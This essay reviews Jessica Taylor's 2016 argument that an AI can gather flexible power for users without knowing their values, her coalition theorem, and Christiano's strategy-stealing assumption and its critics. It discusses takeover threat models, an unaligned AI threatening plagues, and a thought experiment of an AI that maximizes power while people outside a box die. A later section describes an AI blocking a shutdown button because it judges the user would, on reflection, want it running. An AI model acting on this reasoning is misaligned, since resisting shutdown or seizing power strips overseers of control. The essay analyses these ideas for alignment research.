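# Can a helper AI gather resources for users without knowing their values?

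## What the 2016 post claims

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their users want. One old difficulty is that people often don't know what they want, at least in the long run. They can still hire help. An investment manager can make a client richer before the client has decided whether to spend the money on a house or give it to charity, and a locksmith can make a house safer without asking what is in it. Could an AI do this on a much larger scale, gathering money and security for its user now and leaving their purpose to be decided later?

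Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, argued that a helper AI could, to a fair extent, gather resources for users without knowing their values. Taylor was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and she wrote for the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for short technical notes. MIRI (2017) announced the post in its February newsletter. GreaterWrong (2016), a mirror of the discussion site LessWrong, lists the post under her username, jessicata, with the date 30 December 2016. She refers to it as her own in a later post about coalitions.

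The title of Taylor's post refers to convergent instrumental subgoals. An instrumental subgoal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal, and it is *convergent* if it is useful for almost any final goal, as money, security and knowledge are. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, credits a leading statement of the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People usually use the idea to argue for worrying about AI, because if power is useful for many different goals, AI systems with many different goals have a reason to seek it. Taylor instead argues that if power is useful for nearly any goal, it is useful for the user's, whatever that is, so an AI can start collecting it early. "Power" here means influence whose holder can decide later how to use it, which later writers call flexible influence.

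A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before seeing the evidence. An AI's *value model* is its internal picture of what its user ultimately wants. An *aligned* AI tries to do what its user wants and does not pursue other goals of its own.

### The gap Christiano wanted to close

Taylor tells her readers to begin with *Scalable AI control*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the wiki Arbital. Christiano wants to minimize the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can serve other values. The way people build AI might create such a gap. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, works best where somebody can score the results, and much of what people care about is hard to score. The strongest systems might then optimize for a simple proxy for what people care about.

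One of his illustrations is a car that learns to drive by imitating people. A human driver who expects the car ahead to brake still takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to the brake lights, and a faithful imitator reproduces that delay. It therefore performs worse than any car trained directly to drive smoothly without crashing. Alignment researchers call an AI *competitive* if it is nearly as effective as any other AI, aligned or not, that people could build, and they would say the imitator is not. The *alignment tax* is the capability, time or money that someone gives up to make an AI aligned.

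In slides that share the essay's title, Christiano (2017) pairs a "benchmark AI" with an "aligned analog". The analog has to be nearly as efficient as the benchmark and keep up as the underlying techniques improve. If researchers can't build it, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI grows in influence. Society then faces a legal and political problem, which is harder or easier depending on how close researchers came to building the analog. The *unaligned benchmark*, in this sense, is the unaligned AI that an aligned AI has to match in gaining power.

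Measuring the gap is difficult because some goals are harder to reach than others. Suppose one AI works for people who want a just and flourishing civilization, and another works for someone who wants as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip AI will probably come closer to its goal, even if the other AI's engineers made no mistakes. Christiano therefore compares how well the two systems achieve the subgoals they share, such as getting money, energy and protection from attack. He adds that solving the problem for shared subgoals alone would already be pretty good news. In the Arbital essay, he attributes most catastrophic scenarios to AI systems failing to pursue those subgoals effectively on our behalf.

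### Shares of power

Taylor quotes that passage and adds the premise that most of the matter and energy a civilization could ever use lies beyond Earth. Provided that nothing like a severe nuclear winter stops everyone from reaching it, she expects humans' share of it to roughly match their share of power when space colonization begins. If humans held 30% of the power then, they would end up with about 30% of the reachable universe. On this view, the most important questions are whether anyone gets there at all and how power is divided in the long term between humans and AI systems. She thinks that keeping the balance in favour of humans is most of the alignment problem, and she expects making AI beneficial in the short term and preventing global catastrophes to be easier to think about afterwards.

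This is a strong premise, and Taylor spends little time defending it. It would fail, for instance, if a small early lead in space grew into a monopoly. But it gives her a quantity to protect, the user's percentage, and a reason to care about percentages more than absolute amounts.

Some kinds of power are more useful for some goals than for others, so the convergent subgoals are, in her words, not "totally convergent". An undated LessWrong post, *Resource gathering and precorriged agents*, illustrates this with an attempt to design an agent that wants only to gather resources. Let *u* be the number of paperclips in the world. An event in a distant galaxy, which the agent can't influence and which has a 50% chance of happening, will decide whether the agent values *u* or −*u*. Until the agent finds out which, the expected value of an extra paperclip is ½ − ½ = 0, so it is indifferent to paperclips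 but still has every reason to gather resources for later use. Yet if the world has a committee that sets the proper number of paperclips, the agent will try desperately to become its president, while having little interest in who runs a similar committee for staples. The post proposes spreading the agent's possible future goals over a wide range, each balanced by its opposite, but someone still has to choose the range.

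### The green sun and the blue sun

Taylor's example is a sun that will turn either green or blue in ten years. Nobody knows which, and people disagree because they started from different priors, so argument doesn't resolve the disagreement. Some solar panels absorb green light and others absorb blue. A person who owns only green-absorbing panels will have plenty of energy if the sun turns green and little if it turns blue, so measuring that person's power takes at least two numbers.

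If the user thinks the sun will turn green, the AI should buy green-absorbing panels. If the user is undecided, or the AI can't easily elicit their beliefs, Taylor proposes a conservative strategy of splitting the user's budget between the two kinds of panel in the same proportions as everyone's purchases. In her example, 60% of all panels absorb green, so the AI spends 60% of the user's budget on green-absorbing panels.

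Suppose buyers spend 100 units on panels, 60 on green-absorbing ones and 40 on blue-absorbing ones, and 5 of the 100 units are the user's. Panels of the wrong colour produce nothing. The other buyers spend 57 units on green and 38 on blue, and these amounts stay fixed while the user considers different splits.

| User's 5 units | Share of output, green sun | Share of output, blue sun |
|---|---|---|
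| 3 green, 2 blue (copying) | 5% | 5% |
| 2.5 green, 2.5 blue | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| 5 green | 8.1% | 0% |
| 5 blue | 0% | 11.6% |

An even split is a bet on blue, even though it looks like the neutral choice for someone with no opinion. Only copying the others' ratio gives the user the same share under either sun, whatever the numbers. If the others spend *G* on green and *B* on blue, and the user spends a total of *b* in the same ratio, the user's share is *b*/(*G* + *B* + *b*) in both futures. Shifting money toward either color raises the share under that sun and lowers it under the other, so any other split leaves the user with less than 5% in one of the two futures, however likely a green sun is.

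The rule protects the user's position relative to other people. The user gets 3 units of output under a green sun and 2 under a blue one, so a blue sun makes them poorer, along with nearly everyone else. Under Taylor's premise about shares, this is not a loss, but it would be one for someone who needs 3 units to heat their house.

Copying also puts a user who holds a firm belief at a disadvantage. Someone who is 90% sure of a green sun and commits entirely to green has an expected share of about 7.3%, compared with 5% from copying. At 62% confidence, the two expected shares are equal. Taylor concedes that her rule is worse than acting on a definite belief, but defends it by arguing that it leaves the user no worse off than before.

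The copying rule still implies a prior. A buyer trying to maximize their expected share against these competitors would choose the 3–2 split exactly when they thought a green sun 60% likely. Copying therefore means adopting the competitors' *effective prior*, the one their purchases imply, whether or not they would admit to it. Taylor argues that if engineers can work out the effective prior of an unaligned benchmark AI, they should be able to build an aligned AI that uses a similar prior and is competitive with the benchmark in all possible futures. She later proved a similar theorem about coalitions, which contributed to Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The idea there is that a group of humans can match whatever a similarly sized unaligned AI does to gain influence.

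Taylor moves rather quickly here from copying everyone to copying one rival, and the two strategies can give different results. Suppose that one rival owns 20 of the 100 units and has put 18 into green and 2 into blue. A user who copies this rival buys 4.5 green and 0.5 blue, and will have a quarter of the rival's output whatever happens. But if the overall totals are still 60 and 40, the user's share of all output is 7.5% under a green sun and 1.25% under a blue one. The user has kept pace with the rival but may have lost ground to everybody else, and which of these matters depends on who threatens the user.

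### From beliefs to values

In a parenthesis, Taylor extends the argument from missing beliefs to missing values, treating a prediction that the sun will be green as equivalent to caring more about futures in which it is. They are equivalent because an agent maximizing expected value multiplies the probability of a green sun by how much it cares about what happens under one, and only the product affects whether it buys green panels. If a buyer thinks the two colours equally likely but cares one and a half times as much about the green future, the products are 0.75 and 0.5, a ratio of 60 to 40. This buyer makes the same purchases as one who cares about both futures equally and thinks green 60% likely. So if an AI can do without the user's probabilities, it can also do without knowing how much the user cares about each future.

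She treats two other kinds of preference the same way. She compares a discount rate, which is how steeply a person marks down later benefits, to something like a prior about which times matter. Preferences about which parts of the universe to colonize resemble a prior about which places matter. An AI that can't tell how patient its user is could copy how its rivals divide their holdings between assets that pay off next year and assets that pay off in fifty years.

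Forum users at the time were already discussing the idea of treating probabilities as degrees of caring. The discussion around Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem*, a post about how agents should assign probabilities to logical facts, uses the phrase "caring measure" for such weights. It also raises a puzzle. One would expect how much an agent cares about something to stay fixed, but an agent that learns logical facts has to keep revising the weights. The equivalence between probabilities and degrees of caring holds for a single purchase of solar panels, but less well for an agent that learns over many years. It also applies only to values that work as weights on times, places or kinds of future. A user's objection to how the AI earns the money is a different sort of value, and the AI can't infer it from the makeup of the rivals' portfolio.

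### How much the AI still has to know

The title of Taylor's post claims only that an AI can sometimes gain power for its user without good priors about facts that are hard to verify, provided it can estimate the priors of the agents the user wants to keep up with. The solar panel example supports this well. Taylor doesn't claim that an AI needs no knowledge of its user's values at all, though a reader could infer this much wider claim from the post. She ends by recommending that the AI estimate what types of power a benchmark would acquire and then acquire the same types for the user, a general strategy that covers much more than the colour of the sun. But she also writes that the AI should gain the kind of power the user cares about, and she suggests copying for cases where this is hard to find out.

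Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also on Arbital, distinguishes two kinds of value learning. An AI that learns your values ambitiously could go on pursuing your goals after your death, or rebuild the kind of civilization you would have wanted. One that learns them narrowly would know that you want an appointment on Tuesday and don't want to inconvenience anyone. Christiano counts acquiring resources as a narrow goal, along with staying in control of the AI systems you deploy, and he thinks an AI with only these goals need not be at a significant disadvantage against its competitors. It would still have to learn what "meaningful control" is, so on this account it needs some model of your values, though the model can be limited.

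The AI has to know who the user is. The copying rule specifies how to divide a budget but not whose budget it is, which can be unclear when the user is a married couple or a company whose directors are suing each other. The AI also has to know what the rivals are acquiring. Rooftop solar panels are easy to count, but a rival may hide its other purchases. The benchmark may also be an AI that nobody has built yet, in which case engineers have to predict what it would acquire.

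The hardest item is what it means for the user to own the result. In the table, the user has 5 units. But if the AI holds the panels in the user's name and keeps the only key to the switch, the ledger still shows 5% and the user has no power. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano wants AI systems that help him "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them", stay informed about what the AI is doing, and correct any mistakes he made in building it. Such an AI is *corrigible*, meaning that it is willing to accept correction or shutdown and keeps people informed and in control. An AI can't copy a way of keeping its user in control from an unaligned rival, because a rival that gathers power for itself has no user to hand it to.

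## The case that copying rivals is enough

Taylor's solar-panel rule covers one purchase by one buyer. In a follow-up post, she proved a more general result about games in which many players compete for shares of a fixed total. A large enough group can secure roughly its proportional share by copying its rivals, even without knowing an important fact about the world.

### The coalition theorem

In a *unit-sum game*, each of *n* players chooses an action without seeing what the others have chosen. Some unknown fact *x* may also affect the outcome; in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user’s behalf*, *x* was the colour of the sun. Each player receives a non-negative share, and the shares add up to 1. The game is *symmetric* if the share an action earns doesn't depend on who takes it, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

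A *coalition* is a set of players who choose together. Its *policy* is a probability distribution over the combinations of actions its members could take. The members can therefore randomize as a group. For example, they could toss one coin and all buy green-absorbing panels if it lands heads.

Taylor's theorem holds for any whole number *k* greater than 1. Given the other coalitions' policies, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players has a policy that earns it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected shares, whatever *x* turns out to be. The expected shares are averaged over the players' own coin tosses but not over *x*, so the coalition doesn't need a prior about *x*.

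For example, with *k* = 100, a game of 1,000 players could have 990 in the coalition and ten rivals. If the outsiders form several coalitions, Taylor treats them as one. The 990 split into 99 groups of ten, and each group independently picks its actions at random from the rivals' policy. If the ten rivals toss a coin to decide between green and blue, each of the 99 groups tosses its own coin.

There are now 100 groups of ten players, all following the same policy. Because the game is symmetric, they all have the same expected share for any given *x*. These shares add up to 1, so each group's is 1%, which leaves the rivals with 1% and the coalition with 99%. If the players don't divide evenly into groups, the coalition's leftover players can do whatever they like. The *k* groups still have equal expected shares that add up to at most 1, so the rivals can't expect more than 1/*k*.

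The coalition doesn't have to understand why the rivals' policy is good. If the rivals know the colour of the sun and have bought accordingly, the 99 groups benefit from that knowledge without having it. If the rivals are wrong, everyone makes the same mistake and the shares come out the same.

Taylor restricts the theorem to majorities because minorities can do very badly. Suppose 100 players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and those who choose the most popular number split the total. A coalition of 51 picks a number at random, keeps it secret, and has all its members choose it. Each outsider has a one-in-a-hundred chance of choosing the same number, so the other 49 players can expect less than 1% of the total between them, whatever they do.

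That trick depends on 51 players keeping a secret, and Taylor points out that a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her copying policy is less vulnerable because each group of ten only has to coordinate as well as the ten rivals do, and the groups share no secret.

### The colour game

The theorem doesn't prove that a majority always gets at least its proportional share. One commenter under Taylor's post said roughly that it did, then took it back after seeing a counterexample from Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher. The LessWrong user cousin_it suggested the simplest version, in which five players each choose red or blue. The players who choose the less popular colour win. Each loser pays one unit, and the winners divide the money equally.

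Adding one unit to every player's result and dividing by five turns these payments into shares of a fixed total. The winners then split the total equally and the losers get nothing. Suppose two players form a coalition, and one chooses red and the other blue. The remaining three can see this and respond however they like.

| Choice of the three | Players on red and blue | Share of the three | Share of the two |
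|---|---|---|---|
| All red | 4 and 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Two red, one blue | 3 and 2 | 50% | 50% |
| One red, two blue | 2 and 3 | 50% | 50% |
| All blue | 1 and 4 | 0% | 100% |

The three are 60% of the players but can't get more than half the total. Under the original payments, the best they can do is pay two units and receive one and a half. Copying still works for two of them, who match their rivals by choosing one red and one blue. The third has no rival left to copy, so whichever colour this player chooses becomes the more popular one and loses.

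Taylor's theorem still holds, because it guarantees the three only half. Their 60% is above 1/2 but below 2/3, so the largest *k* that applies is 2. Armstrong's game shows that the bound is *sharp*, meaning that no theorem about all symmetric unit-sum games could guarantee them more.

With more colours the gap gets wider. Suppose there are 100 colours and 100 rivals, each on a different colour, against a coalition of 199. The coalition has almost two thirds of the players but can't get more than half. It has to put someone on every colour, since a rival alone on a colour would win, and its other 99 members can't fill all the colours a second time. If one more player joins, the coalition can put two members on every colour, so that each has three players. Everybody then wins, and the coalition's share rises from a half to two thirds.

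The loss from leftover players is tiny for large majorities. A coalition with 98.5% of the players is guaranteed about 98.48%. So the colour game matters a lot if aligned and unaligned AI systems are almost evenly matched, and very little if nearly all of them are aligned.

The theorem doesn't specify how a coalition divides its winnings. Armstrong notes that two of the three players could choose red and blue, agree to share only with each other, and leave the third with a certain loss. If the coalition is humanity, a guarantee about its total winnings still allows some people to get nothing.

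### What the majority has to know

Taylor considers her theorem good news if a large majority of powerful AI systems turn out to be aligned, because under her assumptions those systems could win a large share of the universe without good priors about *x*. She concedes that it is unsurprising for a coalition to get a share proportional to its size, and she names two difficulties.

The coalition has to know something about its rivals' policies to copy them. It needs to know that they are tossing a coin and what they will do in each case, but not how the coin will land. In the game, the coalition is given this information. A real rival may have good reasons to hide it, and the coalition may only find out after the best opportunities have gone.

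The other difficulty is that a good action usually depends on one's circumstances. Suppose a rival that owns a port buys the warehouses next to it. A coalition whose port is in another country gains little by bidding for the same warehouses, and should probably buy the ones next to its own port. Taylor therefore suggests treating an "action" in the game as a rule that turns a player's circumstances into a strategy for gathering resources. But she doesn't know how to infer such a rule from a rival's actions, and leaves that for further work. The rule is easy to guess in the warehouse example, but it would be much harder to guess for an AI whose plan has thousands of steps, each chosen for reasons that its human competitors may not understand.

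The argument depends mostly on symmetry. The proof works because rivals in the game can gain an advantage only through what they choose to do, but in the real world one side may be faster, better hidden or more willing to hurt people.

### Christiano's assumption

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends the idea from games to the real world. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size, measured more by resources than by headcount, has an analogous strategy that wins about as much flexible influence. If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest, the humans can think of themselves as 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI, and can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. This is Taylor's theorem with *k* = 100, with the assumption in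 place of symmetry.

He believes something like this mainly because a plan for getting rich seldom depends on what the money is for. If an unaligned AI can make a fortune by designing drugs, an aligned AI of equal ability can too, and the only difference is who gets the money. Since the influence gained this way is flexible, people can start gathering it before they know what they want in the long run.

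Some strategies give influence to other people, for example by favouring trading partners who share one's values. Christiano thinks a group can copy these too if its values are at least as common as the rival's. A majority can therefore copy a minority's strategies of this kind, though the reverse isn't always true, much as in Taylor's game.

The analogy has a gap, which came up in the comments. An unaligned AI has a definite long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and seeks flexible influence only as a means to that goal. An aligned AI without such a goal can't run the same search for a plan. Christiano agreed, and replied that the assumption is meant to cover this step by holding that a good plan for shaping the distant future can be turned into a plan for gaining flexible influence. For example, a paperclip AI's plan might begin with buying power stations and end with wire-bending machines,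 and the human version would keep only the power stations.

Christiano also gave what may be the best short defence of the whole position. The AI should look for a strategy that is good for its user, but even if it understood nothing about the user, it should at least find one that is useful for many different long-term goals. On this view, knowing the user's values can improve the result, but the AI is still competitive without that knowledge. The user's request can be as general as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", as Christiano put it in his September 2019 essay. He counts this as a short-term preference because it concerns what the user wants the AI to do now and leaves the distant future open.

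Christiano doesn't think the assumption is really true, but he regards it as a good enough approximation to work from. He thinks about the dangers of AI as ways in which it could fail, and lists eleven. The word "assumption" has caused some confusion. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, suggested that Christiano was proposing a goal, namely that researchers should work to *make* the assumption true. He argued that this would be a good idea only if it isn't too hard, and if people who held on to their share of influence would then get most of what they really want. Otherwise, it would make more sense to try for a decisive lead over unaligned AI, or to get the world's governments to coordinate against it. Christiano answered that he had meant a premise for other arguments, as in "if strategy-stealing holds, this AI would lead to an acceptable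 outcome". He agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

The name comes from a different argument in game theory. The *strategy-stealing argument* shows that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins in games such as noughts and crosses, where two players take turns, both have the same moves available, and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had such a strategy, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The argument fails in chess, where having to move is sometimes a disadvantage.

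The game-theory argument proves that the second player can't force a win, without finding a strategy for either player. Christiano's assumption is about many parties who act at the same time and can each partly succeed, and the humans in it need to find a strategy they can carry out. The assumption therefore takes its name from the game-theory argument but gets hardly any support from it. Taylor's theorem is closer to the assumption, though it holds only for majorities that know their rivals' policies.

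### A hundred years to decide

If the AI gathers flexible influence, somebody eventually has to decide how to use it. Taylor and Christiano discussed this with Wei Dai in the comments on another of Taylor's posts, about why Christiano and MIRI disagreed over how to align AI. Christiano wanted aligned versions of whatever AI techniques prove most powerful, while MIRI's researchers preferred to work out the principles of intelligence first. Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either. He thought that people would need to solve hard philosophical problems to find out what they really value, that nobody knows how philosophical progress works, and that learning enough about it to build it into an AI would probably take decades.

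Taylor replied with a thought experiment. An AI puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing. It gains as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and after 100 years it asks the people inside what to do next. They don't have to know their values by then, since they can settle some questions and put off the rest for another century. Taylor admitted that the plan has unattractive features, such as the death of everyone outside the box. She asked whether designing such an AI would require solving the philosophical problems, and whether it would be much less efficient than an AI designed to make paperclips.

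Wei Dai thought that 10,000 of the sanest and most philosophically able people on Earth might come up with a reasonable answer in 100 years. But the billions of other people would put their resources into their own AI projects, so the plan would start with a small percentage of the world's power and would already have lost most of the potential value. These 10,000 people would be a minority, and Taylor's theorem guarantees nothing to minorities.

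Christiano replied that the people inside only have to be able to make some progress. He thought even one person with a day to think would be enough, though a larger group with more time would do better. Wei Dai wanted them to be able to solve every important philosophical problem eventually, and to leave enormous power unused until they knew how to use it safely. He asked how many people would vote to go back in the box for a second century. Christiano imagined the box growing into something like a small city and later a small country, where people could live well while they made up their minds. This would make the wait easier, but it wouldn't help the people who were never let in. The natural remedy is to shelter everyone, which would make the box much like an ordinary society with very good defences.

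Wei Dai next worried about defending the box of humans. Other AI systems would have strong reasons to attack it, and getting a manipulative message to someone inside might be enough. The defending AI would have to stop every attack, including those using technologies nobody can foresee. Christiano answered that the box should be no harder to protect than the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could refuse to pass on messages. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI can check copies of itself against each other, spread out through space or move to tougher hardware, while a box of humans can do none of this. Christiano replied that this difference would matter only until people could run as software and be protected by the same defences, and he saw no reason to expect large losses before then.

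The objection they explored furthest was Wei Dai's expectation that AI systems would merge and pool their goals, because a merged system wastes less effort on duplicated work and failed bargains. The strongest coalition might then destroy the others and take everything. An AI instructed to wait 100 years and ask has no definite goal to contribute, so it might have to change itself, perhaps badly, or lose.

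Christiano proposed that two parties with equal influence could merge by building a joint AI to secure control of future resources, then tossing a coin later to decide which of them gets to use those resources. Wei Dai objected that this is a fair deal only for someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose 100 units are at stake and the loser keeps one. A party that values each unit equally would be about as happy with the toss as with a guaranteed 50. If the other party's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, it would value the toss only as much as a guaranteed 10.

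Christiano thought that the cautious party was probably facing a coin toss anyway, since a rival that doesn't mind risk can keep gambling until it has either lost everything or become strong enough to win a war. Wei Dai then described three parties that each hold a third of the universe, where two could join forces to destroy the other. If they can't agree on terms, the result is a stalemate and each keeps its third, so the cautious party has a secure share to lose. Christiano said that examples like this raised his estimate of the danger only a little, and that bargaining was a separate problem to work on. He was looking for evidence that a particular problem would be serious, while Wei Dai wanted assurance that none of them would be.

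Another commenter doubted the last step of Taylor's plan because, after a century of thought, the people in the box may have new ideas about how an AI should make decisions, and an AI designed without those ideas may not understand their instructions. Someone replied that the AI could aim to do what its users want each day, which would include stepping aside once they prefer a better design.

Christiano argued that the AI needs to understand what it means for the people in the box to control resources, and that this is much easier than philosophy in general. He didn't think anyone had to formally define "box" or "meaningful control" first. He thought the AI would have to understand these ideas well enough to capture most of the value, as a competent trustee does. Wei Dai still thought an attacker might find a loophole in whatever the AI took "secure" to mean, and the two eventually dropped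 the example because they kept repeating the same arguments.

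## The case that values cannot be left out

Copying works in Taylor's games because every player has the same moves. Most of Christiano's 2019 essay, including his list of eleven possible failures, gives reasons to doubt that this is true of people and AI. He considers alignment failure the most important. If every smart AI ended up pursuing paperclips, building one would help only people who shared that goal. But several of the other ten failures would remain even if engineers could align AI perfectly, because they come from what people value.

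### Moves people can't copy

People want to stay alive, and an aligned AI may also need them alive so that they can work out what they want and tell it. A paperclip AI has no people to protect. It can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people live on, and people can't threaten it in quite the same way. Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so they may be vulnerable too. As a last resort, an aligned AI could put some people in cold storage and revive them later. Christiano thinks this would work and is very unlikely to be necessary, but that most people would be very unhappy if it were.

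If an AI does whatever Paul wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what Paul wants, without killing him. People could defend themselves by tightly controlling how they talk to each other, but they would probably find this much harder to bear than avoiding physical danger. Some values may also spread more easily than others. If it is easier to talk people into a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than into anything subtle, its followers can recruit in a way that others can't copy. Christiano thinks this may matter more than the danger to Paul, because it could do damage before AI is very powerful. He is happy for good arguments to change people's minds, but not for a computer to search every possible argument for one that works.

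Threats are another problem. If 99% of agents hold value X and 1% hold value Y, the Y-agents could threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the X-agents would have no way to copy this. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, because no player in her games can destroy the prize. Christiano has no strong view about how serious the problem is, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

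Christiano worries less about recklessness, where an agent that doesn't mind the risk of extinction uses dangerous technologies that others avoid. He thinks killing everyone by accident is much harder than doing it on purpose. Wei Dai pointed out that deliberate killing is a problem too, since some people want everyone dead, for instance to end suffering, and could build an AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that such people would have an advantage.

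His list also includes Wei Dai's worry about AI systems merging. Two AI systems with explicit goals can write down a compromise between those goals and pursue it together. People who want flexible resources have to set up some kind of government to manage whatever they win. The unaligned 1% might therefore form one very efficient coalition while the other 99% fail to form 99 equally good ones. Christiano thinks people already have adequate ways of coordinating and doesn't expect this to be a big problem. He also worries less about the remaining items, which include values drifting from one generation to the next and institutions pursuing their own ends.

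The last item is that people have other uses for their resources. Suppose an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the long-run future, while humans control 99% and spend only a tenth of their share on the future. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the total spending on the future, and Christiano wouldn't be surprised if it ended up with about 10% of the influence. He calls this a one-time advantage, and thinks a majority might win some of it back by taxing savers. Wei Dai found this too glib, because people might decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the distant future, and even a one-time loss could then deprive them of much of the universe's potential value.

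The advantage is also a one-time gain only if people invest their tenth and don't spend any of it or its returns. Suppose everyone earns 10% a year, and the rival AI reinvests everything while people spend half of what they earn. The AI's share of all resources grows from 1% to about 9% after 50 years, and passes half after about 99 years. An aligned AI can't match its rival's savings rate, because its users want to spend the money.

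Scruples have the same effect. Wei Dai suggested that the best way to gather resources might involve creating computer programs that suffer, and that an unaligned AI might choose such a method so that people couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

One commenter thought that these worries understated the danger of a surprise attack. He imagined two equally quick gunfighters, one of whom plans to copy the other. By the time the copier sees that the winning strategy is to shoot first, it is too late. Someone answered that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, so nobody has to wait and watch the rival. The first commenter replied that people would have to know they had a rival, and that a hidden group with 0.25% of the world's resources might be able to kill nearly everyone in a single strike. This advantage also depends on values, because a group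 willing to kill everyone doesn't need to know who its enemies are, while people who want to spare bystanders have to find the group first.

### Correction against competition

Wei Dai argued that a corrigible AI, which accepts correction even when its user is wrong, will do much worse than one that understands the user's real goals and pursues them directly, especially when unaligned rivals can exploit the user's mistakes. One likely mistake is failing to understand a good plan. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may know that your opponent is taking better positions, but you can't do the same unless you let your own AI choose every move to win, ignoring your ideas about how to play.

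Christiano described a similar dilemma in an interview. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. You can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things your AI could do.

He replied to Wei Dai that the AI shouldn't take the user's business ideas too seriously. He had in mind a user who asks broadly for flexible influence, rather than one who says "start a car company" after hearing that car companies are profitable. If a user who wants flexible influence expects other agents' resources to be more useful than the ones their own AI is gathering, they would want the AI to do what the others are doing.

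Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses. The phrase seemed to mean small wishes, like getting an appointment on Tuesday, when Christiano argued that his AI would be safe, but to include seeking power when he argued that it would be competitive. Christiano replied that the AI that follows only small wishes was meant for one step of training. The AI that people eventually use would learn from an even smarter AI, whose estimates of what resources are worth would draw on all the knowledge unaligned systems have. He also said that by "preferences" he meant what users would want on reflection. A user may not be able to tell whether they are still in control, so the AI can't just go by what they say.

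Serving what users would want on reflection makes an AI more competitive, but could also make the AI harder to correct. Wei Dai recalled that MIRI's researchers had defined corrigibility so that people could always press a shutdown button and have it work. If a user reaches for the button but the AI believes they would, on reflection, want it to keep running, the AI has a reason to stop them. Christiano agreed that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, even where they wouldn't choose it on reflection, to guard against errors.

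Christiano's reply reintroduces a model of the user's values, though a smaller one than a full account of what the user ultimately wants. The AI mostly needs facts about markets and rivals to acquire influence, but to make sure that the user can *use* that influence, it also needs to know what the user would accept as being in control. Christiano also wants it to avoid any downsides that the user would consider serious. An AI can learn from a rival that bribery is the quickest way to get a building permit, but not whether its own user would object.

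The AI also has to predict how the user would think things over, and Wei Dai didn't think anyone had shown that this is easy to learn. If the AI gets it wrong, it may overrule the user based on what it imagines a wiser version of them would want. Christiano accepted that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and he thought this was where failure was most likely. The safest part of his proposal is probably the simplest, that the AI should get into a good position and ask the user later.

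### An AI that is better at some goals than others

Even an AI that tries to do everything its user asks may be much better at some tasks than at others. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, thinks strategy-stealing can fail this way within a single AI, even without a rival. He calls an AI, or a method of training one, *compatible with strategy-stealing* if it is about equally good at achieving all the goals people might want to give it.

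Some goals are harder than others, so Hubinger measures how unusual the AI's performance is. The measure uses a list of everything the AI could do, weighted so that simple courses of action count for more, and ranked by how well each one serves a given goal. If choosing at random from the best 1/1,024 of the list would do as well as the AI, then the AI's *optimization power* for that goal is 10 bits, because halving the list ten times leaves that fraction. The general formula is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the fraction that matches the AI. Hubinger repeats the calculation for every goal people might give the AI and asks for the standard deviation of the results to be small. An AI with 12 bits for every goal would pass, but one with 20 bits for making money and 5 for making people happy would fail. Its performance would match about the best one-millionth of the list for the first goal and the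 best 1/32 for the second.

His example is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. Suppose he has an AI that tries to do whatever he tells it but is much better at making money than at achieving anything else he cares about. He might give it a lot of power to enrich Google, without realizing that his other goals will lose out in the long run. Or he might realize this and do it anyway, because Google's competitors use similar systems.

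This is a problem for Taylor's argument, because money is the standard example of something useful for almost any goal. Money is only that useful if somebody can turn it into what the goal requires. If Pichai's AI can turn a billion dollars into two billion but is bad at using it to improve the world, the money is less flexible than it looks. Copying a rival would widen the gap between these two abilities if the rival's methods were also best at making money.

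One commenter asked why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it works out the others. They probably could, but a company that did this would earn less than one whose AI didn't wait. Another commenter pointed out that complicated goals take longer to specify, which could make an AI look uneven when it isn't, and Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this.

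### Whether aligned AI can keep up

Holding back is one form of alignment tax. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an undated reference entry, describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If aligning a system means losing all of its performance, people have to choose between unaligned AI and none. The entry's contributors expect the real tax to lie in between.

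People can lower the alignment tax or find ways to pay it. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, discusses lowering it by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align existing ones. EA Forum's *alignment tax* gives examples of paying it, such as persuading individual developers to accept it or helping groups of them coordinate. Only lowering the tax could produce an aligned AI that matches the unaligned benchmark without anyone else's cooperation.

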